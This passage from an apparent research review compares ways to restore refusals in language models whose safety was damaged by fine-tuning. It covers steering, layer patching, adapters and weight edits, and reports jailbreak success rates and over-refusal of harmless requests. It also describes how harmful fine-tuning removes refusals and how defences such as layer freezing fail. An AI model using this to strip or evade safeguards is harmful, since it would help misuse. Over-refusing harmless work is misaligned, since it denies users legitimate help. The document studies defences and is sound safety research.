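3. Subtract the count for the weakened layer from the count for the strengthened layer, and divide by the size of the change (0.1 or 0.2). The larger of the two results is the layer's score.
4. Select the layer with the highest score and the layer with the lowest.

In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 had the highest score, +200, and layer 12 had the lowest, −185. A score of +200 means that strengthening layer 13 by 10% gave 20 more refusals than weakening it by 10%, or 40 more if the score came from the 20% change. Both layers are close to the jump in refusal Lee and colleagues found between layers 12 and 15 of the same model. The two methods may be detecting the same part of the network, but a match in one model could also be a coincidence. The scaling test also measures refusals of harmless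 prompts, which may depend on different layers from refusals of harmful ones.

After the customer's fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues train a LoRA adapter on the two selected layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The adapter learns new weight changes rather than copying or imitating the clean model's states.

The adapter is active only for prompts that look harmful. For each new prompt, SLDR takes the last token's hidden state at the highest-scoring layer and compares it with stored states from harmful and harmless prompts. If it is on average more similar to the harmful ones, the adapter switches on. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model answers without the adapter. CAST uses the same kind of switch for steering.

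In the main experiment, 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful and the rest taught Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews. Before repair, Llama-Guard rated 11.4% of the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful prompts unsafe. SLDR reduced this rate to 0%, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at 92.4%. The clean model had an unsafe rate of 1.5% and an accuracy of 70.6%. In Mistral-7B, SLDR reduced the unsafe rate from 49.4% to 0.1%. When Llama had been fully fine-tuned, the rate after repair was still only 1.1%, even though the repair used LoRA.

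Most of these attacks were fairly weak. Even when all 1,000 training examples were harmful, only 36.7% of the unrepaired Llama's replies were unsafe. After Lee and colleagues' attack with 100 examples, 94 to 98% of replies were unsafe, though the requests were different.

These results depend heavily on the switch. When Zhang and colleagues left the adapter on for every prompt, accuracy on a news classification task dropped from 84.3% to 72.7%, while unsafe replies fell only from 0.3% to 0.1%. Limiting the repair to two layers was therefore not enough to preserve accuracy on the task.

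If the switch is reliable, an operator whose model uses a LoRA adapter for its new skill could make a simpler repair by turning the adapter off whenever a prompt looks harmful, so that the clean model answers. This needs no second copy of the model, recovery training or choice of layers. It would have removed most of the unsafe replies in the main experiment, judging by the clean model's rate of 1.5%. Like SLDR, it would fail whenever the switch fails, and it would not help with a harmful-looking request that needs the new skill.

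### Training the model to reproduce a safer state

SafeReAct is closer to layer restoration, because it trains an adapter to change the hidden states themselves. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, developed it mainly for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Some of these models come from base models that never had safety training, so no clean model exists to copy from. SafeReAct makes its target from the damaged model instead:

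1. Score the model's neurons on reasoning problems and on safety data, multiplying the size of each weight by the size of the inputs it receives.
2. Remove the neurons that rank in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety.
3. Give this pruned model harmful prompts, each followed by a reminder not to produce harmful content, and record its hidden states at every fifth layer.
4. Train a LoRA adapter on the full model so that its states at those layers match the recorded ones when it reads the same prompts without the reminder.
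5. During the same training, keep its states on reasoning problems close to their original values. This goal has no weight at the start and as much weight as the first by the end.

With h for the adapted model's state at layer i and h_pruned for the pruned model's, the training in step 4 minimises

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(prompt) − h_pruned,ᵢ(prompt + reminder)‖

Pruning made the two models that Li and colleagues tested clearly safer, whereas removing a random 20% of their neurons did not. They conclude that reasoning training hides the safety behaviour without erasing it. The adapter then gave these results on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests:

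| Model | Accuracy before and after repair | Unsafe replies before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Llama-8B | 88%, 87% | 33%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 92%, 91% | 45%, 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 94%, 94% | 23%, 0% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 93%, 91% | 43%, 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical | 77%, 74% | 66%, 6% |

The accuracy figures are for medical exam questions for the last model and GSM8K for the others. The safety improvements are large and the loss of accuracy is small. On AdvBench, the four reasoning models gave at most 1% unsafe replies after the repair. But neither benchmark was a fully independent test, because Li and colleagues used AdvBench to build the safety data for pruning and JailbreakBench to choose how much to prune. Also, none of the models had lost its refusals through a deliberate attack.

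SafeReAct chooses its layers without a search. In the 8B model it uses layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, because earlier work had found that training a few layers was enough. Li and colleagues varied the overall strength of the training but did not compare sets of layers.

An operator who has the clean model could use its states as the target in step 4. This would produce a trained version of the lockstep patch that runs as a single model and could use whichever layers worked best in a sweep.

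### The choice of layers and the choice of content

In the most direct test of layer selection, Zhang and colleagues trained the SLDR adapter on one of the two selected layers, on both, or on other layers, and measured the share of unsafe replies.

| Layers with the recovery adapter | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Lowest-scoring layer only | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring layer only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
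| Both | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other layers | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The results don't support the paper's claim that using both layers is essential. On Qwen, the highest-scoring layer alone did as well as the pair. On Mistral, where the damage was far worse, training other layers removed almost all of the unsafe replies. The scores differ in steps of 0.1 points, which suggests about 1,000 test prompts, so the gap between 0.9% and 0.2% on Qwen would be roughly seven replies. That gap may be real, but most of the improvement came from training an adapter, whichever layers it was in.

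The content of a repair seems to matter more. Li and colleagues compared SafeReAct with circuit breakers, which train a model's states on harmful text to move away from their original values, using the same layers and LoRA settings for both. On the distilled Qwen-7B, 45% of replies were unsafe without any repair, 47% with circuit breakers, and 1% with SafeReAct. A comparison of SafeMERGE and Safe LoRA suggests the same. Both use the same layer test, but on Qwen, SafeMERGE's merging reduced unsafe replies much more than Safe LoRA's projection did. That comparison is less exact, because Djuhera and colleagues tuned the two methods separately and the methods may have changed different layers.

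Different tests also select different layers. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores for Llama-3.1-8B with those from three other defences. Their top five layers were 13, 12, 10, 8 and 15. One of the other defences had two of these in its top five. The other two had none, and one of them selected layers 0 to 4. If all four tests are meant to find the layers that matter for safety, either some of them are wrong or many different layers can support a repair.

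### Evidence from editing facts

Research on factual knowledge suggests that many layers could work. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing, a form of activation patching, identifies the best layer for changing a fact. They used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and 652 facts it could state correctly, such as which country a city is in.

Causal tracing adds random noise to the city's name so that the model no longer gives the right country. It then copies in hidden states from a run without noise, a few layers at a time, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The edits used ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits should work better at layers where tracing had recovered more of that probability.

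The tracing results did not predict how well edits worked. At layer 6, where ROME edits are usually made in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME works at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for three other editing methods, and for measures of whether an edit carried over to paraphrases and left similar facts alone. Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers but happens to be stored in only some, so an edit at another layer can override it.

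Tracing was most informative when the edit resembled the tracing itself. In one variant, the team edited the model to give the correct answer despite a noisy input, and tracing explained a further 3% of the variation. Repairing refusals is more like this variant than like inserting a false fact, because it restores an original behaviour after a disruption. A patching sweep may therefore be a slightly better guide for repairing refusals than for inserting false facts, though 3% is still very little.

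Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact, whereas a refusal sweep averages over many harmful prompts to find one layer for all of them. Their main result is therefore weak evidence about such averages, and in their data, which layer was edited mattered a great deal. They also studied only short factual statements, in two models no larger than GPT-J.

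Behaviour that is less like a single fact may follow the same pattern. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Adding a fixed vector to each head, as in ordinary steering, worked much better at heads chosen with probes than at random ones. But when they trained the best possible change at each set of heads, the chosen heads and the random heads both did about as well as training the attention output weights in every layer. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

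A copied clean state works in Llama at layer 15 but not at layer 12, perhaps because the damaged layers above have to use the state as it is. A trained adapter can adjust its output to what those layers respond to, which may be why SLDR's adapter worked at nearly any layer in Mistral. If so, a patching sweep should be more useful for placing a copied state or a fixed refusal direction than for placing a trained repair.

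Wang and Veitch did not study refusal, and SLDR's comparison covers only two models, so this explanation needs a direct test. One test would be to start from a model that has lost nearly all of its refusals and train the same adapter at the layers a sweep selects, at evenly spaced layers and at random ones. Lee and colleagues tested a related question, whether freezing the layers up to the transition depth protects refusals. When they repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, all six models still lost nearly all of their refusals.

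## Which repair leaves harmless requests and other abilities intact?

A repair tested only on harmful prompts can look complete when it isn't, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly. After Lee and colleagues steered a damaged Qwen2.5-14B, it refused 98% of harmful requests but also 66% of plainly harmless ones. The clean model refused none of the harmless requests.

Full restoration should cause fewer false refusals than a fixed push, but it overwrites much of what the fine-tuning taught, including any useful skill.

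### Why a fixed push reaches harmless prompts

Because steering adds the same αr to every prompt, the difference between the steered states of a harmful prompt x and a harmless prompt y is

(h(x) + αr) − (h(y) + αr) = h(x) − h(y)

Adding αr moves the states of both prompts toward refusal by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. If the model refused whenever a state's position along r passed some threshold, adding αr would have the same effect as lowering that threshold by the length of αr.

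The number of harmless prompts that end up above the threshold depends on how well the harmful and harmless prompts were separated. Suppose the two groups' positions along r follow bell curves of equal width, and someone increases α until the model refuses 98% of harmful prompts.

| Distance between the two averages, in standard deviations | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3% |
| 3 | 17% |
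| 2 | 52% |
| 1 | 85% |

In this simple picture, the Qwen result corresponds to a distance of about 1.6. Real models are more complicated because their later layers use the whole state, not just its position along r. Still, the picture suggests that steering will cause more false refusals in a damaged model than in a healthy one, at least where fine-tuning has brought the two kinds of prompt closer together, as it had in the model Chhabra and colleagues measured.

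Refining the refusal vector r may not be enough to leave harmless requests intact. Sheng and colleagues describe methods that remove the part of r linked to false refusals but still add the resulting vector for every prompt. When they plotted hidden states before and after applying one such method, Surgical, the states of harmless prompts still moved considerably. CAST, AlphaSteer and SPECTRA instead adjust the strength of the intervention for each prompt.

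### False refusals of ordinary instructions

Chhabra and colleagues compared SPECTRA, their weight edit, with five other methods. They gave five fine-tuned models 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, before and after each repair, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify false refusals. The table shows the increase in false refusals, in percentage points.

| Repair | Gemma-2, finance | Gemma-2, medical | Llama-2, finance | Llama-2, law | Llama-2, medical | Average |
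|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steering | 91.2 | 88.9 | 93.4 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 94.0 |
| CAST (steering with an on/off switch) | 55.8 | 65.9 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 63.8 | 61.9 |
| Steer2Edit (steering turned into edits of model components) | 18.8 | 17.4 | 22.5 | 21.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| SafeMERGE (mixing selected layers with safer ones) | 16.4 | 11.2 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| ROSI (a rank-one weight edit along a refusal direction) | 7.3 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
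| SPECTRA | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The team ran the competing methods themselves. They tuned SPECTRA separately for each model and list its settings, but they don't report how they tuned the other methods or how much safety those methods restored. These omissions matter most for plain steering. An increase of 94 points means the steered models refused nearly everything, so the steering was far stronger than any operator would accept. Weaker steering would cause fewer false refusals and probably restore less safety. A fair comparison would tune every method to the same attack success rate before counting false refusals.

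SPECTRA's own scores are also easier to interpret next to the safety it added. In the finance version of Llama-2, false refusals rose by only 0.1 percentage points, but the edit barely reduced compliance with harmful finance requests, from 12 of 142 to 10. The finance version of Gemma-2 is much better evidence. Its compliance fell from 102 of the 142 requests to 10, and from 21% to 0% on AdvBench, while false refusals rose by 1.3 points.

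But Alpaca is an easy test because few of its instructions sound dangerous, and Chhabra and colleagues also used it for the harmless prompts when they calculated the refusal direction. So the comparison doesn't show how SPECTRA affects harmless questions about poisons, weapons or hacking.

SafeMERGE did well on task accuracy in its developers' own tests. If the 15-point increase in refusals here is typical, a repair can preserve benchmark accuracy and still make the model refuse many more ordinary requests. The increase may come from the extra safety training in the model that SafeMERGE mixes in, the settings used in this comparison, or both.

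### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

*PatchBench* is a harder test. For each harmful prompt that a model had answered, another language model wrote 29 neighbours. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation, capitals or spelling. Five keep the request's structure but give it a harmless purpose, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question. For a request about building a pistol silencer, the harmless neighbours might ask how to quieten a washing machine or who invented the silencer.

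The paper calls its four repairs "activation patching", but all are forms of steering. None copies a state from a clean model, so the results are not evidence about layer restoration. The models are also ordinary chat models that fail on some prompts, not models damaged by fine-tuning.

The four methods are CAST, AlphaSteer, AST and AdaSteer. AST adds the same refusal direction as CAST, but for every prompt. AdaSteer combines a push toward refusal with a second push that counteracts it on prompts the model should answer, and both vary by prompt. The table averages results for Qwen2.5-3B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model has 50 original failures, which are included in the harmful prompts.

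| Steering method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Range across models, harmless neighbours answered | Average change in MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4% | 98.4% | 97.1 to 99.2% | – |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% | 28.4 to 66.8% | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% | 70.8 to 91.4% | −1.3 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% | 65.3 to 96.0% | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% | 73.8 to 95.8% | −7.0 |

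Gemma gives the cleanest comparison because it refused almost the same share of harmful prompts with AST (87.1%) as with AdaSteer (87.6%). With AST, it answered only 28.4% of the harmless neighbours. Adjusting the steering strength for each prompt, as AdaSteer does, raised that to 86.7%. The gap between the methods was smaller in Llama, which refused about 88% of harmful prompts with either one and answered 47.8% of harmless neighbours with AST and 65.3% with AdaSteer.

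Tuning explains some of the differences elsewhere in the table. The researchers chose AST's strength to maximise refusals of harmful prompts while keeping replies coherent, and they used the same strength for CAST. The ranking also changed on Llama-4-Scout, a much larger model with 109 billion parameters. It answered 94.5% of harmless neighbours and refused 62.5% of harmful prompts with AST, compared with 74.8% and 79.7% with AlphaSteer. The method alone is therefore a poor guide to how many false refusals to expect.

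The measurements seem fairly sound. Labels from WildGuard, the classifier used on the replies, matched the majority of three human annotators on 92.6% of a sample of 202. WildGuard more often missed a refusal than mislabelled another reply as one. When the team rewrote the neighbours with GPT-4o, the averages for the steering methods changed by about two points or less, except for CAST's share of harmless neighbours answered, which fell from 80.3% to 73.9%.

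CAST's results are another reason to doubt the comparison by Chhabra and colleagues. In *PatchBench*, CAST raised refusals by 8 to 26 points on harmless prompts designed to resemble harmful ones. In their comparison, it raised refusals by 56 to 66 points on ordinary instructions, which should have been easier. Fine-tuning may have made CAST's threshold unsuitable, or the settings may have been poor, but the published figures don't show which.

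### General ability is a separate measurement

Developers often check a repair for side effects with a broad test such as MMLU, but this can miss false refusals. In *PatchBench*, CAST barely changed Llama's MMLU score (68.28 to 68.21) but reduced the share of harmless neighbours it answered from 97.1% to 70.8%. Gemma's MMLU score fell by half a point, while its answer rate on the neighbours fell by 22 points.

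One reason may be that multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities a model gives to a few fixed answers, so a model can favour the right answer and still refuse when asked to write a reply. MMLU questions also seldom look like requests for weapons or malware, so a switch such as CAST's may stay off for most of them.

The opposite happened with AlphaSteer on Mistral. The share of harmless neighbours answered fell by only 3.4 points, but MMLU fell by 10.3. AlphaSteer leaves alone the directions that a sample of ordinary instructions uses, but exam questions preceded by worked examples may also use other directions, in which case the push would affect them. A good score on either harmless neighbours or MMLU therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

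For SPECTRA, Chhabra and colleagues measured general ability on five benchmarks of reading and reasoning. Scores fell by an average of 0.3 points across the five models. The finance version of Gemma-2 did worst, falling from 91 to 86 on BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, and from 80.5 to 77 on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

All of these scores are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per benchmark. The BoolQ drop would then be ten questions, and chance could easily produce a drop that large in at least one of 25 comparisons. However, the model with this drop also had the largest safety improvement and the most added false refusals, so the edit may have caused some of the loss.

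The models largely kept their specialist skills on the benchmarks used. The two medical models' scores on two sets of medical questions did not change, and the law and finance scores changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points. Results were much less stable on a test of longer conversations. The share of conversations in which the finance Gemma kept to earlier instructions fell from 29.4% to 13.0%, while for the medical Gemma it rose from 10.1% to 23.5%. The models succeeded too rarely before the edit for this test to show whether SPECTRA harms conversation.

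Copying 17 attention heads from a clean model into one trained to give bad medical advice left accuracy at 100% on the school science questions in ARC-Easy. But the average logit margin rose by 4.3, compared with 0.2 after copying 17 randomly chosen components. The copied heads clearly affected more than medical answers, and accuracy, already at its maximum, couldn't show by how much. The increase may mean only that the clean model was more confident about science, and it isn't damage in itself.

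The one-direction repair in that study also left accuracy at 100% when it removed the direction at a single layer, but reduced accuracy to 89% when it removed the direction at every layer. The number of layers a repair affects can therefore matter as much as the number of directions.

In this search over components, the researcher checked for side effects by rejecting any head that reduced the science score beyond a set limit. But such a check avoids only the harms that someone thought to measure. In a related search for the components behind sycophancy, three heads in the first layer passed the science check, but disabling them one at a time reduced the model's agreeableness score from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%.

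### What restoration does to harmless prompts

Full restoration adds d(x), the difference between the clean and fine-tuned models' states on prompt x. This difference is zero for any harmless prompt that fine-tuning did not affect, and for other prompts, adding it restores the clean model's state. This is the main reason to expect fewer false refusals from full restoration than from adding a fixed refusal direction.

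A patch at the last layer reproduces the clean model's false refusals, which for Llama-3.1-8B are 4 to 6% of the harmless questions in XSTest. A patch at a middle layer gives the damaged layers above it a clean state. Because those layers have learned to comply with almost anything, they should refuse harmless requests no more often than the clean model does. This isn't certain, because they never received clean states during fine-tuning.

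Lee and colleagues ran a control that comes close to testing whether patching causes false refusals. They patched in clean states from a harmless prompt, so the upper layers received little information except that prompt, and the damaged Llama never refused more than 10% of the time. If patching caused false refusals as often as steering did in Qwen, the refusal rates would have been far higher.

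But the control used only 40 prompts per run. Lee and colleagues also did not report how often patched models refuse XSTest questions, which is what an operator would want to know.

Their results for another repair support the idea that undoing fine-tuning has fewer side effects than adding a refusal direction. They removed the two strongest directions of LoRA's weight change from each matrix. Across 12 runs on three models, refusals of AdvBench requests rose from 1.0% to 94.0%, compared with 95.5% in the clean models. False refusals on XSTest rose to only 0.8%, below the clean models' rate.

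Restoration also brings back any false refusals that the fine-tuning was supposed to remove. Suppose a hospital trains a model to answer questions about drug overdoses because the clean model refused them. Those refusals are part of the difference between the two models, just like the refusals of harmful requests, so a patch would tend to restore both.

### The earliest layer that works

In a model with L layers, only the L − 1 − ℓ layers above a patch at layer ℓ keep the effects of their fine-tuning. The table lists that number alongside the refusal rates from Lee and colleagues' sweep of Llama-3.1-8B.

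| Layer patched | Harmful prompts refused | Layers that keep their fine-tuning, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77 to 91% | 16 |
| 18 | 90 to 93% | 13 |
| 21 | 92 to 94% | 10 |
| 24 | 93 to 96% | 7 |
| 27 | 92 to 96% | 4 |

After layer 18, each step down the table discards the fine-tuning of three more layers but restores almost no additional refusals. Someone without these results might choose layer 27 to be safe and lose the fine-tuning in all but four layers. A patching sweep is therefore useful for finding the earliest layer that restores enough refusals.

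That layer can be deeper than the transition depth. An operator who needs Llama to refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts in every training run would have to choose layer 18 instead of 15. The benefit also varies between models. In Yi-1.5-9B, a successful patch leaves only about eight of the 48 layers fine-tuned, so the operator may do nearly as well by serving the clean model.

Counting layers gives only a rough estimate of how much skill survives, since a skill may be spread unevenly over the network. Some evidence comes from training runs in which Lee and colleagues used task data with 5% harmful examples and varied which layers could change. They measured the negative log-likelihood of reference answers to new questions, which is lower when the model gives them a higher probability.

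| Layers that training could change | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 1.94 |
| All 32 | 1.44 to 1.53 |
| 18 to 31 | 1.52 to 1.56 |
| 0 to 13 | 1.35 to 1.37 |

Training only the upper 14 layers produced most of the improvement from training all 32, so the layers above a patch can hold much of what a model learns from such data, which is encouraging for restoration. But training only the lowest 14 layers worked even better, so when fine-tuning can change every layer, much of the skill may end up in the lower ones, where a patch at layer 15 or 18 would erase it.

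### How much of the skill would remain?

Measuring how well a patched model retains the skill it learned in fine-tuning would settle this. Neither the sweep by Lee and colleagues nor the medical-advice experiment could measure that, because the fine-tuning in both taught the models no useful skill.

The missing test would start with a model that fine-tuning has both improved at a task and damaged. For each layer ℓ, researchers would measure refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, and the share of the new skill that remains:

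Share kept(ℓ) = (S_patched(ℓ) − S_clean) / (S_damaged − S_clean)

where S is the score on the task. The share is 1 without a patch and 0 with a patch at the last layer, but nobody can tell from those endpoints how quickly it falls in between. If most of the skill survived a patch at layer 18 of Llama, full restoration would be an attractive repair. If most of it disappeared by layer 10, no layer that restores refusals would preserve the skill.

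The result could also depend heavily on the choice of score. Lee and colleagues applied the same formula to their weight-based repair of nine versions of Llama, which were trained on mixtures in which 5 to 35% of the examples were harmful. For each version, they tested removing different numbers of directions and used the smallest number that restored at least 80% of the clean model's refusals. The repaired models kept an average of 98% of their improvement when scored by the likelihood of 200 reference answers, but 28% when scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a model's written answers match the references.

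ROUGE-L is a crude score, and this one came from only 50 answers per model, so 28% may be too pessimistic. But users read what the model writes, and a repaired model might assign high probability to good answers without writing them. Most of the benchmarks behind SPECTRA's reassuring results are multiple choice, so they could miss the same kind of loss.

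## Does either repair hold when the attack changes?

Researchers usually test a repair by damaging a model in one way, restoring its refusals and then sending it plain harmful requests. In deployment, users may also try jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The model may have lost its refusals through a different kind of fine-tuning from the one the repair was developed on. Its owner may fine-tune it again after the repair, or use it for work that involves long reasoning or operating software. Most experiments on these changes tested steering or weight edits, so predictions about layer restoration are often based on how it works rather than on direct tests.

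### Jailbreaks against a repaired model

Chhabra and colleagues attacked five fine-tuned models before and after repairing them with SPECTRA, their weight edit along the clean model's refusal direction. They used GCG, altered decoding, and two automated attacks that don't need a model's weights, GPTFuzz and TAP. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuned model | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Altered decoding |
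|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, finance | 66%, 1% | 64.7%, 0% | 8%, 10% | 49.2%, 16.0% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36%, 0% | 68.6%, 7.0% | 36%, 0% | 9.4%, 5.6% |
| Llama-2, medical | 31%, 6% | 8.8%, 0% | 22%, 0% | 18.4%, 9.6% |
| Llama-2, law | 66%, 43% | 15.0%, 13.0% | 58%, 0% | 29.6%, 23.2% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62%, 47% | 7.8%, 7.8% | 28%, 0% | 29.0%, 29.0% |

SPECTRA almost eliminated GCG's success on both Gemma-2 models, but GCG still succeeded more than 40% of the time on two of the Llama-2 models. On the finance version of Llama-2, GPTFuzz and altered decoding worked exactly as often as before. One result got worse, with TAP's success against the finance version of Gemma-2 rising from 8% to 10%. All the TAP scores are even percentages, which suggests that each model was tested on 50 requests, so the rise would be a single request.

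TAP never succeeded against the repaired law and finance versions of Llama-2, which GCG still broke often, so resistance to one jailbreak is a poor predictor of resistance to another. Again, there are no scores for the clean models. Chhabra and colleagues expect that a sufficiently adaptive attacker could get around SPECTRA.

Lee and colleagues ran a smaller test of their weight-based repair, which removes the two strongest directions of the LoRA update. They placed harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and counted only the 13 cases where the clean model refused. The repaired model refused in 12 of them. This tests whether a repair returns a model to the clean model's level of resistance, which is about the most anyone can expect from layer restoration.

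### The clean model as a ceiling

If a jailbreak makes the clean model comply, a full patch at layer ℓ is unlikely to make the damaged model refuse. The patch gives the damaged upper layers the state that the clean model computed from the same jailbreak prompt. The clean model's own upper layers turn that state into a compliant answer, and the damaged ones have had extra training in complying.

A model patched at a middle layer is probably a little easier to jailbreak than the clean one, since patching layer 15 of Llama didn't restore all refusals, even of plain harmful requests. However, a string that GCG optimised against the clean model might fail on the patched one just because their upper layers differ. An attacker with access to the patched model could then optimise a new string.

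Unlike restoration, steering can push a state further toward refusal than the clean model would. In Arditi and colleagues' test, GCG succeeded against the clean Llama-2-7B about a third of the time. SPECTRA reduced GCG's success rate against the medical version to 6%, although the two tests used different requests. If a clean model is easy to jailbreak, steering could therefore improve on it, which restoration could not do.

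A patching sweep might still help identify which layers to steer. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this with 250 jailbreak prompts on the safety-trained models from their patching study. They compared steering toward refusal at the five layers where the refusal direction was longest relative to the hidden state with steering at the five layers where patching had the largest effect.

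In a Gemma-2-9B trained to reason about safety before answering, steering at the layers where the refusal direction was longest reduced attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points at the layers chosen by patching. In a Qwen3-8B trained on plain example answers, the reductions were 28.2 and 10.8 points, respectively, but steering at the more effective layers also collapsed its MMLU accuracy. These results are evidence against steering at the late layers where patching has its peak effect, but they don't show whether steering would work well at the transition depth, which usually comes earlier.

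### Protecting the layers that a sweep finds

If refusal depended on particular layers, freezing those layers during fine-tuning should preserve it. Lee and colleagues froze every layer up to each model's transition depth, the shallowest measured layer where patching in a clean state restores at least half of the recoverable refusals. They then repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples, training only the layers above, and ran a new patching sweep on the resulting models. The ranges cover three training runs per model.

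| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal after the attack | Transition depth with nothing frozen | Transition depth after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0 to 1% | 15 | 27 to 28 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0–15 of 32 | 0 to 3% | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0 to 2% | 15 to 18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0 to 1% | 19 | 22 to 23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 31 | 35 to 40 |
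| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0 to 1% | 36 to 40 | 43 |

SPPFT, an earlier defence, freezes a band of middle layers during fine-tuning. Its developers had tested it on ordinary instructions and on data with hidden triggers. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful answers instead, the defence failed in all of them. Refusal rates ended between 0 and 19%, no better than when they froze an equally wide band elsewhere. On Llama, it failed under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

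Freezing did make the replies less harmful. In OLMo-2-13B, Llama-Guard rated 23–63% of them unsafe, compared with 89–95% when nothing was frozen. In Llama the improvement was small, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Across all six models, the share of replies that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect, so the located layers do affect how harmful the replies are, even though freezing them doesn't preserve the refusals.

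The move in transition depth is partly unavoidable. Frozen layers are identical in the clean and damaged models, so patching them changes nothing, and any recovery has to come from higher layers. But this does not explain how far the transition moved. In Llama, it moved ten layers past the frozen region. When Lee and colleagues froze only layers 0 to 5, it stayed at layer 15 in all three runs. The attack therefore did its damage at about the same depth unless the layers there were frozen, in which case the damage occurred much higher up.

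The attack can work by training very few layers. Training only the lowest four reduced refusal to 32% or less in all six models. Training only the last layer reduced it to 13% or less in four of them, but OLMo-2-13B was the clear exception and still refused 90 to 96% of requests.

### When the freeze works

Freezing works much better when an attack uses only a few harmful examples. The next table gives refusal rates after smaller attacks by Lee and colleagues. It omits OLMo-2-13B, which kept refusing after attacks with five and ten examples.

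| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0 to 5% | 91 to 96% | 16 to 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10 to 18% | 95 to 98% | 30 to 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 25 | 1 to 5% | 21 to 52% | 1 to 5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0 to 2% | 33 to 60% | 26 to 35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5 to 13% | 85 to 93% | 80 to 87% |

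On Llama, protection was almost complete at five examples, still held at ten and had collapsed by 25. On Yi, freezing either end worked about equally well, so the sweep added little. Protection also weakened as the harmful share of a mixed dataset rose. When 5% of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama still refused 74 to 92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8 to 14%. Freezing layers could therefore help a fine-tuning service whose customers include a few harmful examples by accident, but it would not stop a customer who deliberately includes more.

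### What the freezing test implies for a repair

Freezing is a form of prevention that needs control over the training run, whereas a repair starts with a model that is already damaged. So the failure of freezing doesn't mean that restoration fails. After the freeze, copying clean states into the damaged Llama still brought refusals back, but only when the copying was done at layer 27 or 28 or above. A patch at layer 27 or 28 leaves the fine-tuning in only three or four of the 32 layers.

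The result of a sweep may apply only to the kind of damage it measured. Patching layer 18 of Llama restored nearly all refusals after the ordinary attack. After the attack with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the same patch recovered at most 11% of the gap between the damaged model and the ceiling. Each newly damaged model therefore needs its own sweep.

The same case poses a problem for steering. SPECTRA compensates for a signal that has weakened before it reaches the steered layer. In the frozen Llama, the state at layer 17 is identical to the clean model's on the same text, so no signal is missing there. Steering at a middle layer would have to outweigh whatever the upper layers have learned. Steering failed badly when Zhong and Li applied it below the layer where they had introduced a compliant persona. Something similar could happen here, though nobody has reported the experiment.

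### A repair that relied on the shape of the damage

Lee and colleagues took their other repair, update truncation, through a similar series of changes. With LoRA's shared dimension set to 16, the singular value decomposition writes the update to each weight matrix, ΔW, as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ

where each term responds to one direction in the input and writes along one direction in the output. The sizes σ run from largest to smallest. Truncation deletes the first two terms and keeps the rest, so it needs no patching sweep and no refusal direction.

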